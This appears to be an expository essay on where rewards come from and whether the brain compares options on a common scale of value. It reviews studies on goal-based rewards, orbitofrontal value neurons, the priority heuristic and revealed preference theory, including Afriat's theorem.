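Another study makes it less clear that the goals in these tasks work as rewards. Pan, Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *When 0 is good*, told 90 people that in some blocks the goal was to get +0 instead of +1. People chose the right key 77% of the time in those blocks, compared with 83% when the goal was +1. The model that best fit their choices combined working memory with a habit-like process, in which pressing a key for a picture makes a person more likely to press it for that picture again, whatever the result. It fit better than a model with reinforcement learning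 because people repeated mistakes more often than a learner who avoids unrewarded actions would. Participants may simply have remembered which key had met the goal. But the same model also fit best when the goal was +1, so this is evidence against reward learning in this kind of task generally, not specifically when the goal is arbitrary.

### Rewarding oneself for the best choice

Goals may affect rewards even when no experimenter mentions them. People enjoy an outcome less when something better was on offer, as when someone orders chocolate ice cream and then sees that the cart also has pistachio. A common explanation is *range adaptation*, in which the brain rescales each outcome according to the worst and best outcomes in its context. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, suggest that people have the goal of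 picking the best option available and reward themselves for reaching it:

reward = ω × (1 if the choice was the best available, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × points

The weight ω varies from person to person. If points run from 0 to 1 and ω is 0.5, a result of 0.5 points counts as 0.75 when it was the best available and as 0.25 when it wasn't.

Seven studies compared the two explanations. In the largest, 800 people learned about pairs of symbols. A win earned 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. In each pair, the better symbol won 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. Later, people chose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair and the better symbol from a 1-point pair. They chose the symbol from the 10-point pair only 42% of the time, even though it earned 2.5 points on average and the other earned 0.75. Both explanations can account for this mistake.

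Molinaro and Collins therefore designed an experiment in which the explanations predict different choices. Fifty people learned about two sets of symbols, A and B. Each set had a low, a middle and a high symbol, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. In set A the middle symbol often appeared with just the low one, and in set B it often appeared with just the high one. Both sets have the same range, so range adaptation gives the two middle symbols the same value. But only A's middle symbol was ever the best one available. When offered both middle symbols, people chose A's 76% of the time. They also estimated that it was worth 56 points on average, compared with 39 for B's. A replication and a control study found the same pattern.

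Range adaptation did fit slightly better in one of the earlier data sets, from 60 people. Molinaro and Collins also inferred the "goal" from choices, and a model in which people remember how each option ranked against the others might predict the same preference. They leave that comparison to later research.

Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, varied the goal by asking people to pick sometimes the best option and sometimes the worst. In most earlier studies, the most rewarding option was also the one that met the goal, so researchers couldn't tell which of the two the brain was tracking. When the instructions separated the two, meeting the goal mattered more than reward for both choices and brain activity. The scans also showed separate signals of expected reward, so the goal hadn't simply replaced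 it.

### Ends and means

Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, distinguishes ends, which a person values for their own sake, from means. A participant who follows an experimenter's instructions to get a fractal may not care about fractals, and may only want to feel capable, avoid boredom or win approval. If the participant wants approval, nativists can still explain the fractal experiments, because approval is the innate reward and the fractal is a sign that approval is coming.

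Rigoli therefore looks for experiments that can distinguish ends from means. In one, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then put them off sugar water by giving it to them with a drug that made them ill. When the rats were later given a lever that switched on the cue but delivered no sugar water, they pressed it repeatedly. They would have had no reason to do so if the cue had been only a means of getting sugar water. In related experiments, animals learned that a cue predicted food and then that a tone predicted the cue. After the food lost its appeal, they stopped responding to the cue but still responded to the tone, as if its value no longer depended on food.

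Rigoli concludes that learning can add new rewards, which he calls acquired incentives, to the reward function. He thinks people also acquire them by adopting the ends they see others pursue.

A nativist can describe the same rats differently. In temporal difference learning, a learned value changes only with experience, and the rats had not seen the cue since the sugar water became unpleasant, so the cue's learned value was out of date. Under Butlin's definition, which limits "reward" to innate values, the rats' reward function never changed. Rigoli considers a similar objection and finds it too strict, but this part of the disagreement is about what "reward" means.

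How long acquired values last without support is a factual question. Animals gradually stop working for a cue when nothing innately good follows it, as nativists would expect. People's acquired values seem to last longer. Rigoli cites evidence that people acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults. These values pose the same problem for nativists as the widower's loyalty to his wife's wishes.

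### Gershman's subjective functions

This view doesn't explain why a person picks one goal over another. In standard reinforcement learning, a goal is worth choosing because of the reward it brings. But if reward is progress towards a goal, that explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield admit that they don't know how people set their goals.

Gershman proposes a way out of the circle. His agents choose goals with a *subjective function*, a rule that scores each possible goal and depends on the agent's own current state. Scoring goals by how much reward they promise would work badly. Reaching any goal brings a reward of 1, so the agent would keep choosing whichever goal was nearest, such as touching the desk. Gershman instead scores a goal by its expected prediction error, U, the discounted sum of the prediction errors that the agent can expect while pursuing it:

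U(s₀) = average of δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

This sum has a simple form. Its first two terms are:

δ₀ = r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)

γδ₁ = γr₁ + γ²V(s₂) − γV(s₁)

When we add them, γV(s₁) cancels. The third term cancels γ²V(s₂) in the same way, and so on down the line. What remains is the discounted sum of the rewards, minus V(s₀). On average, the discounted sum of the rewards is the true value of the starting state under the agent's policy, so:

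U(s₀) = V_true(s₀) − V(s₀)

The expected prediction error is therefore the true value minus the learned value. The terms cancel only if the learned values stay fixed, or nearly fixed, throughout the sum, even though prediction errors change them.

For a goal the agent has already chosen, V(s₀) is a constant, and subtracting a constant leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent therefore pursues its goal as efficiently as any other reward learner. The subtraction matters when the agent compares goals. Here are some made-up numbers for a pianist deciding what to practise:

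| Goal | True value | Learned value | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scale she has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A new piece within her reach | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| A concerto far beyond her | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A piece that is harder than she thinks | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

She chooses the new piece. As she learns it, its learned value rises to match its true value. Once the difference is zero, she moves on, even though reaching a mastered goal still brings a reward of 1.

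Gershman cites several findings that fit this pattern. In gambling experiments, people's moment-to-moment happiness depends strongly on their recent prediction errors. In another study, 4- and 5-year-olds entered a room with some pencils within easy reach on the wall and others that they had to jump for. Most took an easy one when an adult asked for a pencil, but they tended to jump when the adult suggested playing a game to get one. Adults set themselves odd goals too. One man holds the record for visiting the most pubs, at 46,495. But Gershman collected these examples to illustrate the theory, and none of the studies was designed to test it. The children may have jumped because jumping is fun, which a nativist could attribute to an innate reward for play.

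To expect an error of +0.4 on the new piece, the pianist needs a way of forecasting her own errors that is separate from her learned values, perhaps based on experience with similar pieces. If she knew that her learned value was 0.4 too low, she could simply correct it. Gershman says that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and a method for forecasting these errors is one of the things it would need to become one.

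The theory also seems to leave out too much of ordinary life. A person who eats the same dinner every night has no prediction errors to look forward to, but still wants dinner. Gershman offers a mixed version in which the agent also gives some weight to value itself. With a weight of 0.3, the mastered scale would score 0.27 instead of 0. Another answer is that hunger returns each day and creates a new distance from the set point to close. Neither answer explains why rescuing a child should matter more than finishing a crossword, when reaching either goal brings a reward of 1. Gershman notes that the reward functions could be more complicated, but then something has to determine what they reward.

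An agent that can choose its own reward function might choose one that makes every outcome highly rewarding. Gershman argues that his agents would gain nothing from this, since they would come to expect the rewards and the prediction errors would vanish. This argument works for an agent that inflates its rewards, but less well for the mice that pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. If dopamine carries the prediction error, the lever produced that error directly, so an agent that seeks prediction errors should find such a lever irresistible.

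### Can a larger state save the fixed reward function?

The main reply to all these theories is that the reward rule stays fixed and only its inputs change, which is also what nativists say about hunger and puberty. On this view, hunger is part of the agent's environment, just as an apple is.

Juechems and Summerfield accept treating hunger as part of the agent's environment, but think this becomes strained for moods and moral attitudes. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, and less again to a committed vegetarian. Calling a moral commitment part of someone's environment is odd, though the mathematics allows it, as it allows Barto's little man inside the head. But moving hunger, moods and commitments outside the agent leaves the agent without them, so its reward function is no longer what most people would mean by a person's.

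Goals can also be treated as part of the environment, as Gershman observes of his own agents. Suppose a woman trains for a marathon, gives up, and starts writing a novel. We can say that her reward function changed from "1 for finishing the marathon" to "1 for finishing the novel". We can also say that her reward function was always "1 for reaching the current goal", with the current goal as part of the state. Both descriptions assign her the same reward at every moment, so we could not use any record of her rewards to choose between them.

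This rewriting has two problems. First, if the woman really maximized "1 for reaching the current goal" and could choose the goal, she would give up marathons and novels and touch her desk all day. Second, to reproduce Gershman's agent, the fixed rule has to give prediction errors as rewards. These depend on the agent's own learned values, so the enlarged state must include all of those values as well as the current goal.

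This makes the state enormous. In a building with 1,000 rooms, any of which could be the goal, Gershman's robot only has to plan over 1,000 rooms once it has chosen a goal. The rewritten robot has to plan over a million combinations of room and goal, even before we add its learned values, one for each combination. Human goals make the problem worse. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, review evidence that goals shape how people represent situations and actions, as well as how they evaluate outcomes. A single fixed state would need enough detail to serve every goal a person might ever adopt.

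These computational demands help us judge whether a fixed function describes people, although its defenders can say they don't affect whether the description is true. Brains have to meet those demands, and the two designs tend to behave differently. An agent that first chooses a goal and then plans only for that goal is liable to stick with it after something better comes along, as people do. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, scanned 30 people as they pursued goals. Signals in the ventral striatum for the value of alternative goals faded as people made progress, while signals for the current goal's value remained. We could make the rewritten agent equally stubborn by adding a penalty for switching goals, but we would only know to add it after seeing how people behave. If we can adjust the description to fit any result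 in this way, it doesn't predict which result we will see.

The rewriting also leaves open whether the genome specifies what goes into the fixed function. Nativists have a better reply than the rewriting, which is that evolution might have supplied a short rule such as "progress towards the current goal is rewarding" and left experience to fill in the goal, much as a young songbird's teaching signal depends on a song it has memorised. The fractal experiments would then pose no problem for them. But someone who knew this innate rule would learn almost nothing from it about what people want, and could not use it to tell the marathon runner from the novelist.

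Most of the explanation would then lie in how people choose their goals. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that basic needs may lead to simple goals, which in turn require more complex ones. The student might want to be a lawyer because she wants security, and security because she wants food and shelter. If every goal comes from basic needs in this way, and motivates people only because of those needs, the nativists are right and goals are elaborate means of meeting them. Juechems and Summerfield also suspect that people choose some of their goals arbitrarily, or take them from friends and advertisements. The test that Rigoli describes for rats suggests removing the original need to see whether the goal survives. A lawyer who went into law for the money and then wins the lottery is in roughly the same position as the rats with the lever, although she may by then have other reasons to go to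 work.

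## The view that the brain chooses without a common scale of value

Nativists and goal theorists disagree about where rewards come from, but both put different kinds of things on one scale. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, for example, an agent chooses a unit of water worth 0.93 over a unit of food worth 0.16. Neuroscientists call such a scale a *common currency*, and many think the brain has one that covers food, money, safety and leisure. One attraction of the idea is that the brain would have less to store. For 100 goods, it would need 4,950 separate exchange rates to cover every pair, but only 100 values on a common scale.

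Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain normally chooses by comparing options on a common scale of value. They use "value" to mean a single cardinal number for the worth of a specific item or outcome. This number must be comparable across all kinds of goods and must not depend on the alternatives. Value in this sense is closer to *r*, the reward from one drop of juice or one free afternoon, than to learned value.

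Hayden and Niv accept that people have preferences. Someone can prefer oranges to apples because apples turn brown, without assigning a value to an orange. Many choices don't need such a value. Offered an orange or a car, a very thirsty person takes the orange and a person who has to get across town takes the car. When two options are nearly as good as each other, people can pick at random or repeat their last choice. Hayden and Niv allow that the brain may calculate values when it needs to, but they don't think this is its main way of choosing. They mention shoppers who take a long time to choose a brand of tuna, although their time is worth far more than the money they might save. A brain that routinely compared time and money on a common scale should avoid this mistake.

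This dispute matters a great deal to neuroscientists, because they are looking for the computation behind people's choices. Economists can mostly ignore it, since, as Milton Friedman argued, people may behave as if they maximized utility without computing it.

### Choosing from trained tendencies

Some reinforcement learning algorithms adjust the policy directly, without estimating what each option is worth. In the *actor-critic* method, a critic learns one value for the situation, and an actor keeps a tendency to take each action. After each action, the critic computes the reward prediction error, and the actor adds a fraction of this error to the tendency for the action just taken.

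Suppose a left lever gives a monkey 2 drops of juice and a right lever gives 3. Both tendencies start at 0, so the monkey presses each lever half the time, and the critic's estimate is 2.5 drops. Pressing right gives an error of +0.5 and pressing left an error of −0.5. For simplicity, we can assume that the monkey presses each lever once per round, the actor adds the whole error to the pressed lever's tendency, and the critic updates only between rounds. The chance of choosing right is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the right tendency minus the left one.

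| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left tendency (2 drops) | 0 | −0.50 | −1.23 |
| Right tendency (3 drops) | 0 | +0.50 | +0.77 |
| Chance of choosing right | 50% | 73% | 88% |

After the first round, the critic's estimate is 0.73 × 3 + 0.27 × 2 = 2.73 drops, so the errors in the second round are +0.27 and −0.73. The gap grows by 1 every round, and the monkey soon presses right almost every time.

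These tendencies don't determine what the levers are worth. After three rounds the gap is 3, but one round with levers that differ by 3 drops would produce the same gap. The left lever ends up with a negative tendency even though it always delivers juice. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops. The learner may end with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This policy is optimal, but the weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third.

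They also cite evidence that people learn like this. In one experiment, people chose between two options and then saw what both would have paid. Their choices and brain signals suggested that they strengthened their preference for one option and weakened it for the other, as a policy requires because its probabilities must add up to 1. In another experiment, people learned which of two options won more often, and which of two other options lost less often. When they later chose between the worse of the winning pair and the better of the losing pair, they tended to choose the one from the losing pair, although an option that sometimes wins is worth more than one that sometimes loses.

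Trained tendencies would explain this mistake, because the better loser was the favourite in its pair. Range adaptation could also explain it, as could Molinaro and Collins's proposal that people reward themselves for picking the best option available. Both of these explanations still assume that people assign values, but the values depend on context, so the experiment is better evidence against a fixed scale than against valuation altogether.

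### Choosing by one reason at a time

People also choose between things they have never tried, where they have no trained tendencies to go on. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, propose that people choose between simple gambles by comparing one feature at a time, in a fixed order. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* gives the exact rules, which for gains amount to the following:

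1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the maximum gain, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower probability.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

One gamble offers a 50% chance of €500 and the other a 10% chance of €2,500, with nothing otherwise. Both have a minimum gain of €0, so the first step doesn't decide between them. The chance of getting nothing is 50% for the €500 gamble and 90% for the €2,500 gamble. That difference is well above 10 percentage points, so the chooser takes the €500 gamble without comparing the prizes or weighing money against probability.

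When Brandstätter and his colleagues offered this pair to 41 students, 36 took the €500 gamble. Both gambles pay €250 on average, so expected winnings alone can't explain the preference, but a utility function can if extra money matters less the more one wins. If utility is the square root of the prize, for example, the €500 gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √500 ≈ 11.2, and the other has 0.1 × √2,500 = 5. The result also doesn't independently test the heuristic, because the researchers used this pair and three others to decide which feature the heuristic should compare second.

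The heuristic predicts, without adjustable utilities, that people will buy both lottery tickets and insurance, but stricter tests have since given less favourable results. Also, if we raise the €2,500 prize to €1 million, the heuristic still selects the €500 gamble because the minimum gains and the probabilities haven't changed, though few people would make that choice.

Hayden and Niv's argument requires only some workable way, not necessarily this heuristic, to compare options that differ on several features without first turning each option into a single number. For example, someone hunting for an apartment could compare all the rents, then all the sizes, and take the apartment that is best on most features. In experiments where people uncover information piece by piece, they tend to look at one feature across all the options before moving to the next feature. If they were calculating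 a total for each option, we might expect them to look at all the features of one option before moving to the next option.

### Neurons that track the value of juice

The best-known evidence for a common currency comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, recorded from single neurons there while monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is equally likely to take 1 drop of juice A or 3 drops of juice B, a drop of A is worth 3 drops of B to that monkey. Some neurons tracked the value of one juice on offer. Others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, so they would respond about equally to 1 drop of A and 3 drops of B. A third group signalled which juice the monkey had chosen. The value signals did not depend on where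 the offers appeared or how the monkey moved to choose.

The pattern also appears in human brain scans, for rewards other than juice. Activity in the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of food, money, attractive faces and social gains, and it helps predict how people trade these goods against each other. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) draws on such findings, including dopamine responses that combine different aspects of a reward, and concludes that subjective value is a theoretical construct that is physically implemented in the brain.

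Hayden and Niv reply that many other things rise and fall with value. A monkey pays more attention to a better offer, gets more excited about it and moves more vigorously to get it. Experimenters can control for some of these, but not for attention that leaves no trace in the eyes. Even a signal that helps to make the choice may be something other than value. When honeybees look for a new home, each scout checks only three or four of about 20 relevant features of a site, and judges those badly. The scouts then compete to recruit others until one site wins. Their signals are loosely correlated with the quality of the site, but no bee has worked out what the site is worth. (One could object that a scout's signal is itself a crude rating on a common scale.)

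Another difficulty is that many of these neurons respond to an option differently depending on what else is available. In an early study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. Later work by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv think most of the evidence favours a relative code. If so, the neurons may encode the result of a comparison rather than the values being compared.

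Explaining choices by value also risks circularity, because experimenters infer an option's value from how often a subject chooses it. If a monkey chooses apples less often just after an orange, they can suppose that the apple's value has dropped. If the monkey then picks the apple because someone has drawn its attention to the fruit, they can suppose that the value has risen again. If value is allowed to change with every recent event, it can fit any sequence of choices and explains nothing that the events and choices don't already explain.

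The same problem affects the search for value neurons. An experimenter can tell a neuron that tracks value from one that tracks preference only in a case where the two differ, but preference is the only available measure of value. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem", after the lack of an external reference frame in physics.

One of the two ways they suggest to make progress is to change a preference by a method that shouldn't alter an option's worth, such as repeated exposure to it, and check whether the neurons' responses stay the same. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex has changed in experiments of this kind, which is evidence against the view that it is a pure value signal. But a defender of that view can say that exposure does make the option worth more to the subject, so this test runs into the relativity problem again.

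The other test is whether the responses add up. If two pictures each signal 0.1 ml of juice, showing them together should produce a response like that to a single picture signaling 0.2 ml. A monkey that had never seen the two pictures together couldn't have learned a special response to the pair. In 2021 Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this. A positive result would show that the neurons don't merely identify familiar pictures, although they might still be tracking the volume of juice. Mixing two different juices would be a harder test.

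### Changing choices with an electrode

Correlations can't show that a monkey uses these signals to choose. To test whether it does, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, stimulated the region in three monkeys. An electrode can't raise the value of juice A alone, because neurons for different juices sit side by side.

Their solution relied on range adaptation, in which the neurons for each juice spread their firing rates over the range of values on offer that day. Suppose juice A's offers run from 0 to 4 units of value and juice B's from 0 to 10, and a weak current raises the firing rates of both groups by 5% of their full range. This is like adding 0.2 units of value to A and 0.5 to B, so the monkey should shift towards B, the juice with the wider range.

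In 97 sessions, two monkeys chose between juices shown at the same time, and on about half the trials the researchers passed 50 microamps through an electrode for one second. Choices shifted towards the juice with the wider range, as predicted. The size of the shift correlated with the difference in ranges at about 0.34, so the ranges explained roughly 12% of the variation between sessions. In 33 pairs of consecutive sessions, the researchers kept the juices and the electrode position the same and changed only the amounts on offer, and the shift still followed the ranges.

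A separate experiment used stronger currents, of at least 100 microamps, and showed the juices one after the other. Stimulation during one offer made monkeys favour the other (29 sessions for the first offer, 25 for the second). Stimulation during the second offer also made their choices more variable. Ballesta and his colleagues think the current disrupted the valuation of whichever juice was on the screen and, once the monkeys had seen both offers, the comparison between them.

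In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee warned that strong currents can excite fibres that pass through the region, and so disturb other parts of the brain. The same referee thought that if the comparison happened in the orbitofrontal cortex, stimulation during the second offer should have affected both values about equally, so the results counted against that claim. The researchers answered that the first value might be held in memory in some other form, and softened their claim about where the comparison takes place. Another referee suspected that monkeys who couldn't process the offers were falling back on the juice they usually chose. In response, the researchers looked at 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often, and found that the effect of the weak current was if anything larger.

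The weak-current experiment is hard to explain unless something like graded value influences the choice. Attention alone, for example, wouldn't obviously favour the juice with the wider range of offers. But the experiment worked only because the neurons have no fixed scale. Each juice's neurons adapt to the range of offers for that juice, so the same firing rate can stand for different amounts of value. Some other part of the circuit would have to adjust for this before the two juices could be compared on a common scale.

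All the options were also drinks. Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that the same circuit probably handles choices of career and spouse, which goes far beyond anything the monkeys did. Even for drinks, the source of the values is unclear. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) reports that neurons in the brain's taste area represented the flavour, quantity and subjective value of the juice a monkey chose. These signals could contribute to the choice or result from it.

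### Value in learning and value in choosing

*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) is the most direct recent reply to Hayden and Niv. Sripada accepts that an actor with trained tendencies doesn't compare the values of its options when it chooses, but he argues that it uses a common currency when it learns. The algorithms that train these tendencies use a single number based on reward to determine how much each one goes up or down. If a lever brings both food and danger, the learner has to combine the two before it can adjust its tendency to press the lever.

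Hayden and Niv grant that reinforcement learning models presuppose rewards that can be added up, though not rewards as consistent as economists require. Their position is therefore compatible with the training claim, even if the training signal is a single number. They deny that the brain chooses by looking up a stored value for each good. Reward trained the monkey with the two levers from its first press, yet the monkey had no stored value for either lever. A person could likewise have an innate reward function without having a stored value for an orange.

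Sripada argues similarly about heuristics. He concedes that someone who uses the priority heuristic doesn't choose directly by value. But people also have to choose which heuristic to use, and they are fairly good at it. They look at only one or two features when those are enough to identify the best option, and weigh more when many features matter. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths explain this with a model in which people learn how well each strategy works, with a deduction for the time it takes. Their experiments favoured it over three simpler models. This is evidence that people have a scale for ranking strategies, which is a much weaker claim than that they have one for ranking oranges, money and friendship.

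*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* rejects a universal scale of value and proposes that people can compare options only with reference to something more specific, such as a current goal. Defenders of this view cite inconsistent choices, including preference reversals and the effects of adding an option. Suppose an employer is torn between Ann, who has the better personality, and Bob, who works harder. Adding a third candidate much like Ann mainly reduces Ann's chance of being chosen and leaves Bob's almost unchanged. Sripada answers that a common currency can produce this pattern if attention wanders between features while the brain adds up each candidate's advantages. Bob gains whenever attention is on hard work, while Ann and the similar candidate split the gains whenever it is on personality. The example refutes fixed utilities, but the brain could still be using one scale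 to keep the running totals.

The common currency view has become quite hard to refute. Sripada says it would be false for any kind of choice that people make by ranks or fixed rules, and false overall if most of the mechanisms he cites turned out to be wrong. But he also counts a currency that operates only in learning, or only in selecting strategies, as support for the view. The view could therefore be true even if people chose without comparing the values of the options, as Hayden and Niv think they usually do.

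### On demand or by default

The narrower question of how often people and animals compare values when they choose is still open, and experiments with juice are badly suited to answering it. Ballesta and his colleagues varied the amounts from trial to trial, so a monkey couldn't do well by always picking the same juice or always picking the larger amount, and had to weigh flavour against quantity. If the brain calculates values only when it needs to, it would do so in this task, so both sides would expect these results.

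Testing whether the brain computes value by default or only on demand requires choices that involve no weighing. For example, a thirsty monkey might choose between juice and a dry biscuit, or between two levers it has pressed thousands of times. If its brain computes value by default, neurons should encode the values of both options on the same scale as in difficult choices, and disrupting those neurons should make even the easy choices less reliable. If its brain computes value on demand, those signals should be absent or have no effect on its choices until the experimenter introduces offers that are hard to compare. Recordings alone wouldn't be enough, because a brain might compute values without using them to choose.

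Experiments that switch off the orbitofrontal cortex have given mixed evidence. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the inner part of the region in rats that were choosing between goods, and the choices didn't change. The team had earlier silenced the outer part with the same result. The silencing did work, since it disrupted the same rats in another task, where each reward took more effort than the last. When choosing between goods, the rats may have relied on trained tendencies, or on values stored elsewhere in the brain. In mice, by contrast, silencing the region made choices between juices more variable, and the mice fell back on simple strategies, such as taking the same juice as last time or always licking on one side.

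## The view that utility only summarises consistent choices

When Gardner and colleagues silenced part of the frontal cortex in rats, the rats went on choosing between goods as before. Neuroscientists want to know what was guiding those choices. For an economist who takes utility to be only a summary of choices, the rats' utility function stayed the same because their choices did. On this view, a rat or a person has a utility function if its choices meet certain consistency conditions, which economists have worked out exactly.

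### Replacing feelings with purchases

Economists once thought of utility as a feeling. In 1871 William Jevons doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, and suggested estimating them from their effects. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Neuroeconomics*, point out that this made feelings a useless middle step, since economists inferred them from behaviour only to predict behaviour. By the 1930s most theorists had retreated to ordinal utility, but Samuelson still found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in their work. They assumed, for example, that the more tea people have, the less coffee they will give up for another packet of tea. Samuelson asked why anyone should believe this, except that it led to plausible predictions about markets.

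In 1938 he proposed to start from prices and purchases instead. Suppose tea costs $1 a packet and coffee costs $2. A shopper spends $9 on a "coffee basket" of 1 packet of tea and 4 of coffee. She could have bought a "tea basket" of 4 packets of tea and 1 of coffee for $6, so she seems to prefer the coffee basket. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys the tea basket for $9 when she could have bought the coffee basket for $6.

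| | Coffee basket | Tea basket | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: tea $1, coffee $2 | $9 | $6 | Coffee basket |
| Week 2: tea $2, coffee $1 | $6 | $9 | Tea basket |

Under Samuelson's rule, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who buys the coffee basket when she could afford the tea basket must not buy the tea basket on another occasion when she could afford the coffee basket.

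The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time, so it misses cycles of three or more baskets. Suppose another shopper buys three goods and spends $5 a week on a different basket each week. The table shows what each basket would cost at each week's prices.

| | Basket A | Basket B | Basket C | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $5 | $4 | $6 | A |
| Week 2 | $6 | $5 | $4 | B |
| Week 3 | $4 | $6 | $5 | C |

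The top row uses week 1 prices of $2, $1 and $2 for the three goods. Basket A holds 2, 1 and 0 units of those goods, B holds 0, 2 and 1, and C holds 1, 0 and 2. For each later row, every price moves along by one good, and the last price moves to the first good. She chose A when she could afford B, B when she could afford C, and C when she could afford A. No two weeks contradict each other, but no utility function could rank the three baskets in a way that fits all three choices.

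In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap with the strong axiom, which excludes circles of any length. Jean Ville had reached the same result in 1946. The example needs three goods because, as Peters and Wakker (1996) recount, a later proof showed that the weak axiom is enough with only two. Houthakker also showed that someone who satisfies the strong axiom buys exactly what a utility maximizer would. Samuelson had set out to remove utility from the theory, but by 1950 he was describing the project as a new foundation for it.

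Economists have disagreed ever since about what the project was for. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes it as a framework that contains several quite different theories. An economist can use the same axioms and mathematics either to replace preferences with choices or to learn about preferences that exist in people's minds.

### Afriat's theorem

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the observer knows what a person would buy at every possible combination of prices and income. In practice, economists have records of only a finite number of purchases, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed what they can establish from such records.

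Let xₜ be the basket someone buys at time t, and pₜ the prices at that time, so that pₜ·xₜ is what she spends. The basket xₜ is *revealed preferred* to another basket xₛ if

pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ

In words, she bought xₜ when xₛ cost no more. If xₛ cost strictly less, then xₜ is *strictly* revealed preferred to it. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from one basket to another, the second is not strictly revealed preferred to the first. Both shoppers above violate it. GARP is slightly weaker than Houthakker's axiom, because it lets someone switch between two baskets that cost the same, as she might if she liked them equally.

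Afriat's theorem is that the following statements are equivalent, so if one is true of a set of purchases, all of them are:

- The purchases maximize some utility function for which there is always a slightly different basket that would be better.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, such that for every pair of times s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).
- The purchases maximize some utility function that is continuous, always rises when the person gets more, and is concave (roughly, it rises ever more slowly).

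Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) give the inequalities a simple interpretation in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. The number uₜ is the utility of the basket she bought at time t, and λₜ is how much utility an extra dollar would have brought her then. If xₛ would have cost $2 more than she spent, it can be better than xₜ by at most what $2 was worth to her. If it would have cost $2 less, it must be worse by at least that much, because otherwise she would have done better to buy it and spend the $2 on something else.

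The shopper with the tea and coffee bought the coffee basket in week 1 although the tea basket was $3 cheaper, so the tea basket's utility must be at least 3λ₁ lower than the coffee basket's. By the same reasoning, her week 2 choice means the coffee basket's utility must be at least 3λ₂ lower than the tea basket's. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

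If suitable numbers exist, they define a utility function. The utility of any basket x is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) across all the receipts. A computer can find the numbers, or show that none exist, using a standard method called linear programming.

The theorem needs some assumption that people want more. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without one, any purchases could come from a person who is indifferent between everything, since whatever she buys is as good as anything else. The theorem also shows that if any utility function that meets this assumption fits the purchases, so does a concave one. No record of purchases at fixed prices could therefore contradict economists' usual assumption that extra units matter less.

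### Measuring a violation

GARP is a yes-or-no test, and a shopper who wastes a cent once in a hundred weeks fails it as surely as one who buys at random. Afriat's remedy was the *critical cost efficiency index*. We pick a number e between 0 and 1 and count the shopper's basket as revealed preferred to another only if the other cost at most e times what she spent:

pₜ·xₛ ≤ e(pₜ·xₜ)

When e = 1, this is the ordinary definition. As e falls, fewer comparisons count and the contradictions disappear. The index is the highest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

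The tea and coffee shopper spent $9 each week when the other basket cost $6. With e = 0.9, we compare her basket only with baskets that cost up to $8.10. The other basket costs less than that in both weeks, so her choices still violate GARP. They also violate it at e = 0.7, where the limit is $6.30. At e = 2/3, the limit is exactly $6, so each basket is revealed preferred to the other, but not strictly, which GARP allows. Her index is therefore 2/3. The shopper with three goods is more consistent, with an index of 4/5.

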